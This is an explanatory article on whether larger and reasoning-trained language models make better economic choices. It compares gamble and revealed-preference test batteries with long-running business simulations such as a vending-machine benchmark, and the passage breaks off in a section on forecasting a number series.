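# Do larger size and reasoning training make language models better at managing money? Economic choice tests compared with long-running business tests

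## What is being compared: answers to economic choice questions and results from running a business

Large language models are programs that learn to produce text from large collections of writing. Developers increasingly connect them to tools that let them spend money, set prices and place orders, and researchers use two kinds of test to measure how well they manage money. One, a choice battery, is a set of short economic questions or gambles. The researcher gives the model each one separately and scores its answer against a rational benchmark. In the other, a business test, the model runs a business by using tools over many steps, and its score is the money or assets it ends with.

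Suppose a developer releases a new model that picks the better of two gambles in 95 questions out of 100, where the old model managed 70. The new model might also earn more from running a shop, since a shopkeeper who cannot tell a good bet from a bad one will buy the wrong stock. But a shopkeeper isn't given the odds in advance, and a shop can fail because its owner forgot an order. Whether the new model would earn more depends on what the two kinds of test measure and on what changed between the two models.

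### One gamble, four terms

Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors*, use a gamble that pays 20 tokens with a probability of 50% and nothing otherwise. Its expected value, the sum of each possible payoff multiplied by its probability, is 0.5 × 20 + 0.5 × 0 = 10 tokens. A risk-neutral chooser considers only expected value, not the spread of outcomes, and so prefers the gamble to a sure 9 tokens, prefers a sure 11 tokens to the gamble, and is indifferent between the gamble and a sure 10.

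That point of indifference is the certainty equivalent, the sure amount that a chooser values as much as the gamble. To find it, Mikaelson and colleagues at the research organisation Rethink Priorities vary the sure amount from 5 to 15 tokens, ask each of the eleven questions 50 times, and estimate where the model switches from the gamble to the sure amount. A certainty equivalent of 10 indicates risk neutrality. A lower one indicates risk aversion, because the chooser gives up some expected value for safety, and a higher one indicates risk seeking.

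Expected utility is the same sum taken over how much each payoff is worth to the chooser:

EU = p₁ × u(x₁) + p₂ × u(x₂) + …

Here x₁ and x₂ are the payoffs, p₁ and p₂ their probabilities, and u the chooser's utility function. Suppose the utility of an amount is its square root, so each extra token adds less utility than the one before. The gamble then has an expected utility of 0.5 × √20, or about 2.24, which is also the utility of 5 tokens for sure. The certainty equivalent has fallen from 10 to 5 tokens, although the gamble is the same. Daniel Bernoulli argued in 1738 that the value of a gamble depends on who is choosing. In his example, retold in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice*, it makes sense for a rich man but not a pauper to pay 9,000 ducats for a ticket that gives an even chance of 20,000 ducats or nothing.

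Mikaelson and colleagues point out that someone with a low certainty equivalent may take the sure sum because she dislikes uncertainty or because she has little use for the larger prize. Their tests do not try to separate these two explanations.

### The axioms, and why they leave room for caution

The case for expected utility rests largely on a theorem that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern published in 1944. It concerns preferences between lotteries, which are options whose outcomes have known probabilities. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) gives four conditions, or axioms, for these preferences. Completeness means that for any two lotteries, the chooser either prefers one or is indifferent. Transitivity means that a chooser who ranks A at least as high as B, and B at least as high as C, also ranks A at least as high as C. Continuity means that if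 B ranks between A and C, some mixture of A and C is exactly as good as B. Independence means that mixing the same third lottery into both A and B, in the same proportion, doesn't change their order. According to the theorem, a chooser's preferences satisfy all four axioms if and only if they maximise the expected value of some utility function.

The usual defence of transitivity is the money pump. Someone who will swap A for B, B for C, and then pay a dollar to swap C for A ends up with A again and a dollar less, and a trader could repeat the cycle. Independence is more contested. Many people prefer $2,400 for sure to a lottery with a 33% chance of $2,500, a 66% chance of $2,400 and a 1% chance of nothing. Many of them also prefer a 33% chance of $2,500 to a 34% chance of $2,400. The second pair is the first with a 66% chance of $2,400 removed from both sides, so holding both preferences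 violates independence. This is the Allais paradox, and philosophers still disagree about whether such people are making a mistake.

In *Sparks of Rationality*, Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026) turn the axioms into questions for a language model. To test completeness, they ask whether the model would take $100 today or $105 tomorrow, then ask again with the options in the opposite order. A different choice the second time counts as a violation. For transitivity, they ask about every pair in a set of three options. For independence, they check whether the model keeps its preference between two lotteries when they mix the same third lottery into both. For continuity, they offer $20 for sure or a lottery that pays $30 with probability p and $10 otherwise. The model should switch once as p rises from 0 to 100% in steps of five points.

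A model can pass that test wherever it switches, as long as it switches only once. A risk-neutral chooser moves to the lottery when p passes 50%, and a cautious one might wait for 70%, but both pass. The sample prompt does tell the model to maximise its monetary gain, but the score depends only on whether there is a single switch. Expected utility theory assumes risk neutrality about utility but allows different attitudes to risk about money. The philosopher H. Orri Stefánsson adds in *The Economics and Philosophy of Risk* that universal risk neutrality about wealth would be implausible, both as a description of how people choose and as a standard for how they should.

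Many test batteries nevertheless score the risk-neutral answer as correct. *Rationality Report Cards* (Raman, Amouyal and colleagues, 2024) explains that every question needed a right answer and the axioms do not always supply one, so it assumes that utility rises in a straight line with money. It therefore lists "avoidance of risk-averse behavior" as an element of rationality, although users may reverse the scoring if they want a cautious model. *Mind the (DH) Gap!* (Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik, 2026) also compares models with a hypothetical risk-neutral agent that maximises expected payoff. The square-root chooser from the token example breaks no axiom, yet it would give the "wrong" answer to four of the eleven questions, those at 6, 7, 8 and 9 tokens.

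This practice is reasonably defensible for small stakes. Stefánsson cites the economist Matthew Rabin's result that if expected-utility maximisers would refuse an even chance of winning $105 or losing $100 at every level of wealth, they must also refuse an even chance of losing $2,000 or winning any amount, however large. That is absurd, so a sensible expected-utility maximiser with some savings should be close to risk neutral about sums like these. The defence weakens as the stakes grow relative to the chooser's wealth, and a small shop may spend much of its cash on one order.

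Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* proposes, on safety grounds, that AI companies train their systems to be risk-averse about resources such as money and computing power. Such a system would take a sure $40 over a 50% chance of $100, giving up $10 of expected value and failing the risk-neutral standard. A newer model may therefore score higher on this standard because it is better at the arithmetic, or only because it is less cautious.

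### Consistency without a right answer

Other test batteries avoid the problem by asking questions that have no right answers. The researcher gives the model a budget and a list of prices, asks it to buy, changes the prices and asks again. The researcher then checks whether the purchases are consistent with each other. This check comes from the theory of revealed preference, which treats buying one bundle of goods when another was affordable as evidence of preferring the first.

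In *Revealed Rationality*, the economist Isaiah Andrews (2026) sets out the standard condition, the Generalized Axiom of Revealed Preference (GARP). If a chain of purchases reveals bundle X to be at least as good as bundle Y, then X must have cost at least the full budget when the chooser bought Y. The following example violates GARP with two goods, apples and bread, and a budget of $10 each time.

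| Prices (apple, loaf) | Cost of 2 apples and 4 loaves | Cost of 4 apples and 2 loaves | Purchase |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1, $2 | $10 | $8 | 2 apples and 4 loaves |
| $2, $1 | $8 | $10 | 4 apples and 2 loaves |

On the first visit, the shopper chose the bread-heavy bundle but could have bought the apple-heavy one and had $2 left. On the second visit, the shopper chose the apple-heavy bundle, even though buying the bread-heavy one would have left money over. A shopper with stable preferences who prefers more to less would never make both purchases.

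GARP is a pass-or-fail test, so it doesn't show how close a model's purchases come to passing. The critical cost efficiency index, or CCEI, measures this on a scale from 0 to 1. It multiplies every budget by the same factor e and counts a comparison only when the rejected bundle cost no more than e times the amount spent. At e = 0.9 the cut-off is $9, so both $8 bundles still count and the contradiction remains until the cut-off falls to $8. The CCEI is the largest factor at which the purchases are consistent, here 8/10, or 0.8. People often take this to mean that the shopper wasted up to a fifth of the budget, though Andrews notes that common interpretations of the index have drawn criticism.

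The index can also miss a violation. If the second purchase were instead 6 apples and 2 loaves, on a budget of $14, it would have cost exactly $10 at the first prices, so the first purchase would still reveal the bread-heavy bundle to be at least as good. At the second prices the bread-heavy bundle cost only $8, so the second purchase would reveal the new bundle to be strictly better. These choices violate GARP, but the CCEI is 1 because shrinking the first budget by any amount removes the first comparison. Andrews shows that this problem almost never arises when prices are drawn at random and choices use up the whole budget.

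A more serious limit for this comparison is that a perfect score requires only consistent choices. Sydney Afriat proved that purchases satisfy GARP exactly when some utility function explains them, and his theorem does not restrict which function. A shopper who spends every dollar on apples at any price scores 1, and so would a shopkeeper who always filled the shelves with a personal favourite that no customer wanted. Andrews makes the same point about rational-choice tests in general, noting that a perfectly coherent model may be pursuing a terrible objective.

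### Size, generation and reasoning training

Larger models are often newer, and newer models have often had more reasoning training. A finding that "advanced" models choose more rationally therefore does not show which of these differences is responsible.

Size means the number of parameters, the numbers inside a model that are adjusted during training. Some models have more than one relevant figure because they activate only a portion of their parameters at a time. *What Do LLMs Want?* (Cook, Kazinnik and colleagues, 2026) lists, for example, Meta's Llama 4 Scout and Maverick, which have roughly 109 billion and 400 billion parameters in total.

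A generation is a developer's release under a new version number. Mikaelson and colleagues compared fifteen OpenAI models, with three sizes (labelled nano, mini and full) from each of five generations, from GPT-4 to GPT-5.6. They could therefore compare sizes within a generation and generations within a size label. The labels are not parameter counts, so a "mini" in one generation may differ in size from the "mini" in the next. A developer may also change the training data, architecture and training method all at once between releases, so a difference between generations may have several causes.

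Reasoning training is further training that typically begins with supervised learning, in which the model learns to imitate long worked solutions, followed by reinforcement learning, which rewards it for reaching answers that a program can check. The resulting reasoning model writes out a long chain of steps before answering. A conversational model has learned to follow instructions and chat without that training. The cleanest comparisons hold size fixed. Cook and colleagues include three versions of Microsoft's Phi 4, all with 14 billion parameters: a base model, a reasoning version, and a "Plus" version with reinforcement learning added to improve its mathematics. Ge and colleagues pair open models in the same way, including the Instruct and Think versions of Olmo-3-7B, which were trained from one base model. They also examined copies saved after successive stages of training.

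Asking a model to explain its choice differs from reasoning training because it lengthens the answer without changing the model's parameters. Ge and colleagues gave each model the same gambles under three instructions: give only the choice, add a one-sentence justification, or add a short mathematical one. In their study of successive generations of OpenAI models, Mikaelson and colleagues also told the models to explain their thinking first in some conditions, but kept the built-in extended reasoning modes off throughout. Their comparison therefore does not measure what those modes add, although reasoning training may still have shaped the newer models' parameters. Tak and colleagues compared models that generated "thinking" text before answering with models that did not. Any difference between the two groups may come from the training, the extra text, or both.

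### How a business test works

*Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) tests a model by having it run a simulated vending machine. Most parts of the test have counterparts in other business tests. The model starts with $500 and pays $2 a day to operate the machine. Each morning it receives a notice showing what customers bought and whether any email has arrived, and it has to look up anything else it wants to know.

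It then acts by calling tools, which let it search the web for products and wholesalers, read and write email, and check its balance and storeroom. For physical work, it gives written instructions to a sub-agent, a second program that stocks the machine, collects the cash and sets the prices. Each call moves the simulated clock forward by five minutes to five hours, and another tool skips to the next day.

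Most decisions pay off late, if at all. To restock, the model has to find a supplier and send an email listing the products, quantities, delivery address and account to charge. The goods arrive some days later and stay in storage until the model sends the sub-agent to load them. Sales depend on a formula hidden from the model. For each product, another language model, GPT-4o, has set a reference price, a normal level of sales and a sensitivity to price. The simulation adjusts sales for the day of the week, the month, the weather and the variety on offer, and adds some random noise. The only sign that a price is too high is a weak sales figure on a later morning.

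Limited memory makes this harder. At each step the model receives only the last 30,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) of its own history. It can use older information only by saving it in a scratchpad or one of two databases and looking it up later. A run lasts up to 2,000 messages, but ends early if the model cannot pay the daily fee for ten days in a row.

The score is the model's final net worth, which counts cash in hand, cash still in the machine, and unsold stock at its wholesale price. In one run the model ordered 60 cans of Red Bull at $1.95 each. When an order like this arrives, $117 of cash has become $117 of stock, so net worth is unchanged. Net worth rises only when customers pay more than the wholesale price, and it falls by $2 every day whether or not anything sells. A model that judged the purchase correctly but left the cans in the storeroom would therefore slowly lose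 money.

The harness is the software that supplies the model's tools, memory and instructions. Backlund and Petersson kept theirs simple, a basic loop with a few additions, because a more elaborate one can raise a model's performance and may suit some models better than others. The results of a business test therefore depend on both the model and the harness.

### What would count as transfer

Transfer means that a gain on choice batteries also appears on business tests. Showing it requires comparing models from one family, such as a small and a large version from the same generation or the conversational and reasoning versions of one base model. The stronger model must do better on both kinds of test, and the harness must stay the same. Comparing the leading models of two rival developers would not be enough, because nearly everything about them differs. A business test that also gave the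 newer model a longer memory would not be enough either. Repeated runs matter too, because one misread delivery date can decide the result of a single run. Backlund and Petersson ran each model five times.

The way a model answers economic choice questions may not carry over to running a business. Mikaelson and colleagues warn that answers to lottery questions may not predict what models do when they act on their own. Cook and colleagues found a difference even between two tasks that are much more alike than choosing a gamble and running a shop. They gave open models one-off decisions about dividing a sum of money, then a simulated job search in which the model accepts or rejects a series of offers. Choices in the job search were harder to explain by any stable preference.

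A clean test of transfer would compare versions of the same model, such as the three versions of Phi 4, on both gambles and the same vending harness. If the reasoning version beat the base model on gambles but finished with no more money in the vending harness, over enough runs, transfer would have failed in that case. If it won on both, the training would have helped with both, but better choices between gambles would not necessarily have caused the better trading. The same training might have improved the model's arithmetic in the first test and its record-keeping in the second.

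## Model size and economic questions with a correct answer

The simplest way to compare a small model with a large one is to ask both of them questions with one correct answer. In 2024 Raman and colleagues built a large set of such questions, which they later published as STEER. The strongest model they tested, GPT-4 Turbo, dates from 2023, so the scores are old, but they are still useful evidence about size.

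STEER divides economic decision-making into 64 testable abilities, called "elements of rationality". One is ignoring sunk costs. For example, a manager who has spent $500,000 on a project and would have to spend another $800,000 to earn $700,000 should abandon it. Others cover basic skills like arithmetic, as well as games against other agents and decisions on behalf of a group, such as counting votes or running an auction. Raman and colleagues wrote templates for 49 of the elements and used GPT-4 Turbo to turn them into 24,500 multiple-choice questions. Each template has a grade level for difficulty, up to 13, though Raman and colleagues admit that the exact grades are somewhat arbitrary.

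### Size within one family of models

The 14 models tested ranged from Llama 7B (7 billion parameters) to GPT-4 Turbo. Three families of open models came in several sizes, so we can compare sizes within the same developer and generation. The table gives the share of questions each model answered correctly.

| Family | 7 billion | 13 billion | 40 billion | 65–70 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 14.2% | 20.5% | – | 39.7% |
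| Llama 2 | 9.1% | 16.4% | – | 41.7% |
| Falcon | 21.4% | – | 34.6% | – |

Accuracy rose with size in every model family. Model generation mattered much less than size, and the two smaller Llama 2 models did worse than their predecessors. Models with fewer than 40 billion parameters did not reliably beat random guessing. GPT-3.5 Turbo reached 61.7% and GPT-4 Turbo 63.6%, but OpenAI has not published the size of either.

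Guessing on a question with four options gives 25%, so ignorance of economics alone should not push a model's score down to 9%. *STEER-ME* (Raman, Lundy and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up to the benchmark, explains that models sometimes respond with something other than a listed option, which can put their scores below chance. This probably happened here. When Raman and colleagues put up to three example questions in the prompt, all the models improved, including many that had scored below chance. The early advantage of large models may therefore have come partly from answering in the required format.

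GPT-4 Turbo's score also fell quickly as the questions became harder. On the foundational skills, it scored about three quarters of the way from guessing to a perfect score. By grades 3 and 4 it scored about halfway, and from grade 9 onwards it did roughly as well as guessing.

In one of the easier items, the model must choose which of two jobs has the higher expected salary. The first pays $75,972 a year. The second pays $69,183 with a 55.34% chance of a $15,882 bonus. The expected bonus is 0.5534 × $15,882, or about $8,789, so the second job pays $77,972 on average, $2,000 more than the first.

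A question about two firms deciding whether to spend money on holiday marketing was harder for these models. It gives a table of payoffs and states that the competitor will not spend. Spending then earns 10 and not spending earns 3, so the firm should spend. The question tests "best response", which means choosing the action that earns the most given what an opponent does, and GPT-4 Turbo scored below random guessing on that element. The calculation is far simpler than the one for the two jobs, so the model more likely had trouble finding the right row and column in the table. Raman and colleagues note that language models can struggle with tables.

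### How much of this is mathematics

STEER includes arithmetic, optimisation, probability and logic among its elements because the other elements build on them. A model that improves at these skills raises its overall score directly, and also scores higher on the later elements that depend on them. For example, a model that learns to multiply decimals accurately will start to pick the better job, and its score for maximising expected utility will rise, even though only its arithmetic has improved. Raman and colleagues mapped these dependencies and found that models almost always did worse on an advanced element than on its prerequisites. However, the benchmark cannot show how much of the effect of size comes from better mathematics.

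A model can also score higher without being larger. One element tests for the certainty effect, a version of the Allais paradox. It offers $30 for sure or an 80% chance of $45, then a 25% chance of $30 or a 20% chance of $45. The second pair is the first with every probability divided by four, so someone who takes the sure $30 should also take the 25% chance. GPT-4 Turbo closed 8% of the gap between random guessing and a perfect score on this element. When Raman and colleagues asked it to explain its reasoning, it closed 51%.

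Raman and colleagues measured the mathematical part more directly in STEER-ME. Some of its questions pose the same economic task in two versions, one with a linear function and one with a Cobb–Douglas function, which multiplies quantities raised to powers. Models that scored high on plain exponent problems, relative to their own average on the benchmark, lost much less accuracy when they moved from the linear version to the Cobb–Douglas one. The correlation was 0.774, so exponent skill accounts for about 60% of the variation in that loss. Because each exponent score is relative to the model's own average, general ability alone doesn't explain the correlation.

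### Microeconomics and an early reasoning model

STEER-ME has 58 elements, most of which concern consumers and firms that respond to prices they cannot influence. The paper gives inconsistent counts, from 30 to 37, of the elements that became questions. Raman and colleagues tested 27 models, again starting with a small Llama model but now including o1-preview, an early OpenAI reasoning model. To save money, they tested o1-preview on only 13 elements. They tested GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and their smaller versions on 35, and the open models on 20.

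On those 13 elements, o1-preview was the most accurate model. It did well even on profit maximisation, where every other model scored close to chance. None of the other models led consistently, and even large ones did badly on at least a few elements, so size alone did not predict success. o1-preview's lead is consistent with a benefit from reasoning training, but OpenAI has not said how o1-preview differs from GPT-4o in size or data. In a broader benchmark, *Rationality Check! Benchmarking the Rationality of Large Language Models* (2025), OpenAI's o1 scored higher than GPT-4o, but DeepSeek's reasoning model R1 scored slightly lower than the company's conversational model V3.

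Accuracy depended considerably on how the questions were presented. In the "shown" version of the test, the model sees the four options while it works. In the "hidden" version, it sees them only after it has reasoned. GPT-4o's accuracy on profit maximisation was 33.2% with the options shown and 27.1% with them hidden, compared with 25% for guessing. Its written answers explain the drop. One question asked how much capital a maker of leather wallets should add, given uncertain future prices and a cost of expansion. GPT-4o calculated the profit for each of the four options and picked the highest, instead of deriving the best amount. Every correct answer that Raman and colleagues spot-checked from GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet used this shortcut. When they removed the options altogether, no model they tested got more than 10% right, though they left o1-preview out of that test.

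They also replaced one option in each question with a statement that no other option was correct. When that statement was the right answer, accuracy on profit maximisation fell by 20.5% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 15.1% for o1-preview and 11.2% for GPT-4o. So o1-preview, the reasoning model, also got some help from the list of options.

The choice of scoring metric can reverse the order of a large and a small model. When all the listed answers were wrong, GPT-4o-mini recognized this 75% of the time and the larger GPT-4o 70% of the time. But when GPT-4o-mini said that all the answers were wrong, it was right only 45% of the time, compared with 70% for GPT-4o. A score that combines the two rates is highest for o1-preview (0.76), followed by GPT-4o (0.70), GPT-4o-mini (0.56) and Claude 3.5 Sonnet (0.51).

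Many of the remaining errors came from solving a similar, more familiar problem. When asked for the cheapest bundle of goods that reaches a given level of satisfaction, models often looked for the most satisfying bundle within a given budget. This accounted for 51% of GPT-4o's wrong answers on that element and 23% of GPT-4o-mini's. The shares were 49% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 15% for the smaller Claude 3 Haiku. The larger models' mistakes were closer to sound economics and therefore harder for a user to notice. Other errors were more basic. In these questions, the loss to society from a monopoly is the area of a triangle, but o1-preview was the only closed model that calculated it consistently. Nearly 44% of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's responses used the same wrong formula.

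### Graduate problems in 2026

A more recent test removes the multiple-choice shortcut. *Wrong and More Confident* (Akimitsu, 2026) tested 38 models on 60 graduate-level microeconomics problems, each with a single verified answer. Akimitsu keeps the problems private so that they do not end up in training data. The models answered 58.7% correctly on average, with scores ranging from 27.4% to 83.4%, so as of August 2026 questions of this kind still separated strong models from weak ones by a wide margin. Akimitsu ran every model at its default settings, which may understate the ability of models that reason at length only on request.

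Each problem also had a second version with an irrelevant passage, typically 37 words long, that left the correct answer unchanged. Adding the passage lowered accuracy by 12.3 percentage points on average, and accuracy fell for 37 of the 38 models. Models that reason by default lost about as much accuracy as models with no reasoning mode. This matters for inferring business skill from such scores, because a shopkeeper's inbox contains a lot of irrelevant text.

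Akimitsu asked the models every question five times. On an index where 1 means the same answer every time, they scored between 0.86 and 0.88 with or without the irrelevant passage. They gave more wrong answers when the passage was included, but their answers were just as consistent.

### Consistency scores at their ceiling

The CCEI, the index of how well a set of purchases fits some stable preference, also measures consistency rather than correctness. Language models scored well on it very early. In *The Emergence of Economic Rationality of GPT*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2023) had GPT-3.5 Turbo divide 100 points between two goods at each of 25 sets of prices. Depending on the set-up, the goods were two risky assets, payments now and in a month, payments to the model and to another person, or meat and tomatoes. GPT-3.5 repeated each of the four set-ups 100 times, making 10,000 decisions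 in total.

Its average CCEI was 0.998 for risk, 0.997 for both time and sharing, and 0.999 for food. In a parallel experiment with 347 Americans, those who received the tasks in the same form averaged between 0.963 and 0.985. Two years later, Wang, Yao and colleagues (2025) ran the risk and sharing tasks on four newer models in *When Experimental Economics Meets Large Language Models*. The models' averages for risk ranged from 0.953 to 1.000, compared with 0.881 to 0.980 for people in earlier experiments.

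GPT-3.5 scored 0.998 on the risk task, where the maximum is 1, so its successors could gain at most 0.002. GPT-4o scored 1.000. On STEER, by contrast, GPT-3.5 closed less than a third of the gap between guessing and a perfect score, so later models had much more room to improve. Even large and small models can score the same when both are near the maximum. On the sharing task, GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-7B, which has only 7 billion parameters, both averaged 0.994.

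The difference returned when Wang and colleagues made the task more awkward. In the standard set-up the model saw one set of prices at a time. In a second version it received all 25 in one prompt, and in a third it had to choose from 21 listed allocations. These are the average CCEIs for risk:

| Model | One at a time | All in one prompt | Listed allocations |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 1.000 | 0.999 | 1.000 |
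| DeepSeek-V3 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.953 | 0.841 | 0.853 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.980 | 0.739 | 0.902 |

The two small models became much less consistent, but the other two did not. Since the four come from different developers, size is only one possible reason. In 2023, Chen and colleagues found the same weakness in GPT-3.5. When they listed 11 options, its average consistency score on risk questions fell from 0.998 to 0.843. When they stated prices as points per unit of a good instead of units per point, keeping the budgets identical, its score fell to 0.901 on risk questions and 0.698 on sharing questions. People's consistency also fell, but by less.

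GPT-3.5 scored 0.901 even though prices barely affected its choices. The correlation between relative prices and the quantities it bought averaged −0.05. Such a high score is possible partly because even random choices score far above zero. *Experimental evidence of physician social preferences*, a study of how doctors share money, reports an average CCEI of 0.60 for 25,000 simulated people who chose at random, so the useful part of the scale is much narrower than 0 to 1.

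### What makes a consistency test easy to pass

The test is easy to pass when it uses few budgets. For example, the earlier shopper has $10 and first faces prices of $1 for an apple and $2 for a loaf, then the reverse. The shopper fails the test only by choosing a bundle from the third of the budget line nearest to all bread on the first visit and from the third nearest to all apples on the second. Someone who picks a random point on each line does this one time in nine, and so passes 89% of the time.

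Twenty-five budgets leave far more opportunities for a contradiction, because there are 300 pairs to compare. Chen and colleagues simulated random choosers on their budgets and found that 99.9% of them violated the axiom, so the test was hard to pass by luck. However, a simple rule is enough to pass it. A model that always spends 50 points on each good scores exactly 1, because someone maximising the product of the two quantities would do the same. Such a model would also pass Chen and colleagues' second check, which was whether it bought fewer units of a good that became more expensive. Their estimates suggest that GPT-3.5 went a little further and shifted its spending towards the cheaper good, but this does not earn a higher CCEI.

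Andrews points out that these experiments used only two goods and a fairly small number of budgets, and suggests that richer settings might be more demanding. Adding budgets does make the test more demanding, but adding goods generally makes it less so. Crawford and Tian (2026), in *The Empirical Content of Revealed Preference in High Dimensions*, give an example with two budgets in which 82% of all possible pairs of choices are consistent. Adding a third good raises this to about 95%. They prove that, for a fixed number of budgets and under mild conditions on prices, the share of consistent choices approaches 100% exponentially fast as the number of goods grows.

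This happens because choices contradict each other only when spending leans heavily towards goods that are relatively cheap at another set of prices. With two goods, a random choice often leans one way. With twenty, nearly every way of dividing the budget spreads it across many goods, and the leanings cancel out. In their simulation of a standard experimental design with 25 budgets and 20 goods, 60% of random choosers passed. A test based on a whole supermarket basket would look more realistic than one with meat and tomatoes, but it would catch fewer mistakes.

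GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 already had perfect scores on the standard risk task in 2025, so testing a 2026 model on it could show a decline but not an improvement. It is still unclear how well consistency holds up when the setting changes. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) concludes that the results depend on the prompt, the model, its version and the domain. Findings on assigned roles, for example, are mixed. Wang and colleagues told their models to act as people of various ages, backgrounds and occupations and found no effect on the CCEI, but Andrews cites a 2025 study by Wen in which roles such as "economist" or "biotechnology expert" made models substantially less consistent.

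## Larger models, more accurate beliefs and more human-like preferences

In *Behavioral Economics of AI*, Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026) scored models' beliefs and preferences separately. They found that newer and larger models judged probabilities better, but made choices that broke the rules of expected utility more often. A single accuracy score would mix these two faults. For example, a shopkeeper can place a bad order because they misjudge how much will sell. Even if they judge sales correctly, their preferences may be inconsistent, so that the same order looks good or bad depending on how the supplier describes it.

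They tested twelve models from four developers:

| Developer | Older | Advanced, smaller | Advanced, large |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-3.5 Turbo | GPT-4o | GPT-4 |
| Anthropic | Claude 2 | Claude 3 Haiku | Claude 3 Opus |
| Google | Gemini 1.0 Pro | Gemini 1.5 Flash | Gemini 1.5 Pro |
| Meta | Llama 2 70B | Llama 3 8B | Llama 3 70B |

The twelve models are old. The paper dates GPT-3.5 Turbo to 2022 and the others to 2023 or 2024, so "advanced" means advanced for that time. None of them is a reasoning model.

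The comparisons are also less reliable than they appear in the table. Most of the parameter counts are unofficial estimates. There is none for GPT-4o, which came out a year after GPT-4 and scored slightly higher on a standard knowledge test, so calling it the smaller version is a guess. The older models are treated as the same size as the large advanced ones, but the paper's estimates are 200 billion parameters for Claude 2 and about a trillion for Claude 3 Opus. Only Meta's models allow a fair test of each factor, because Llama 2 70B and Llama 3 70B are the same size, and the two Llama 3 models have similar architecture and training data.

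### One belief question and one preference question

Bini and colleagues took sixteen questions from classic psychology experiments, ten about beliefs and six about preferences, and asked every model each question 100 times. They classed each answer as rational, human-like (the mistake most people make) or neither. The models had to give their choice first and then a short explanation, with no other notes, so they chose before writing out any working.

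One belief question describes two hospitals, one with about 45 births a day and the other with about 15, and asks which records more days in a year on which over 60% of the babies are boys. The correct answer is the smaller hospital, because the share of boys varies more in small samples. The chance of such a day is about 15% at the smaller hospital and 7% at the larger, or roughly 55 days a year against 25. Many people answer that the numbers should be about the same. GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.5 Pro chose the smaller hospital in every run, and Llama 3 70B did so in 88 of 100.

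Preference questions state the odds, so there is nothing to estimate. They test whether a model's choices fit together. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky published this pair in 1979:

- You have been given $1,000. Choose between a 50% chance of winning another $1,000 and a sure gain of $500.
- You have been given $2,000. Choose between a 50% chance of losing $1,000 and a sure loss of $500.

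Most people take the sure gain in the first case and gamble in the second. But the two cases offer the same outcomes. In both, the sure option leaves you $1,500 richer, and the gamble leaves you either $1,000 or $2,000 richer with equal probability. If u is the utility of the final amount, taking the sure gain implies

u(1,500) > ½u(1,000) + ½u(2,000)

and gambling to avoid the loss implies the reverse. No utility function satisfies both, so the two popular answers contradict each other.

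GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.5 Pro gave this contradictory pair of answers in all 100 runs. Llama 3 70B never did; it took the sure option both times.

Bini and colleagues score this question more strictly than the theory warrants. They count choosing the sure option both times as the only rational answer and classify gambling both times as "neither". But gambling both times breaks no axiom, and a risk-neutral chooser is indifferent because every option averages $1,500. The stricter scoring did not affect the four large models, since none gambled twice, but it would penalise a risk-neutral model that happened to pick the gamble.

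The large models' most common type of answer to each preference question was as follows:

| Question | GPT-4 | Claude 3 Opus | Gemini 1.5 Pro | Llama 3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The $1,000/$2,000 pair | human-like, 100% | human-like, 100% | human-like, 100% | rational, 100% |
| Even chance of winning $110 or losing $100 | rational, 100% | human-like, 66% | human-like, 88% | rational, 100% |
| A 0.1% chance of $5,000 or a sure $5, then the same with losses | rational, 92% | neither, 100% | neither, 100% | neither, 72% |
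| Driving five minutes to save $5 on a $15 or a $125 calculator | human-like, 81% | neither, 100% | human-like, 100% | human-like, 100% |
| Betting on an urn with known or unknown odds | human-like, 100% | human-like, 100% | human-like, 100% | human-like, 100% |
| $100 now or $110 a day later, then the same choice in 30 days | rational, 100% | human-like, 100% | human-like, 100% | human-like, 93% |

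The models agreed completely only on the urn question. One urn holds 50 red and 50 black balls, and the other holds 100 red and black balls in an unknown mix. People prefer to bet on the known urn whether the $20 prize is for drawing red or black. That would make sense only if the unknown urn held fewer than 50 balls of each color, which is impossible because it holds 100.

### The opposite trends

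Google's models showed the clearest progress on beliefs. Gemini 1.5 Pro gave mostly rational answers to all ten belief questions, the smaller Flash to five, and the older 1.0 Pro to two. On preferences, Anthropic's larger and newer models were more human-like rather than more rational. Claude 3 Opus gave mostly human-like answers to four of the six preference questions, Haiku to three, and Claude 2 to one. Haiku gave mostly rational answers to the other three, while Opus did not give mostly rational answers to any of the six.

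Bini and colleagues estimated the average changes across the four families, in percentage points:

| Change | Rational beliefs | Human-like beliefs | Rational preferences | Human-like preferences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From older to advanced | +41 | −33 | −23 | +27 |
| From smaller to large | +24 | −16 | −33 | +22 (not significant) |

The evidence therefore only weakly supports the paper's summary that larger models have more human-like preferences. Larger models were clearly less rational by the paper's scoring, but some of the lost rational answers became "neither", and the rise in human-like answers could be due to chance. The preference score is also based on only six questions, so changing one answer shifts a model's score by a sixth.

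Differences between developers were about as large as these trends. Llama models were 25 points less likely than OpenAI's to answer a belief question rationally, and Gemini models were 23 points less likely to answer a preference question rationally.

Another possible explanation for the belief results is that larger models have memorized more of the questions and their answers. The hospital question has been in print since 1974, and textbooks repeat it along with the answer.

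### Forecasting a series of numbers

Memory is less of a worry in the forecasting task, because Bini and colleagues generated fresh numbers for it. Each series follows the rule

xₜ = μ + ρxₜ₋₁ + εₜ

Here xₜ is today's value, μ is a constant, εₜ is random noise, and ρ measures how much of yesterday's value carries over. They used six values of ρ from 0 to 1 and set μ to 0, so the best forecast of tomorrow's value is ρ times today's.

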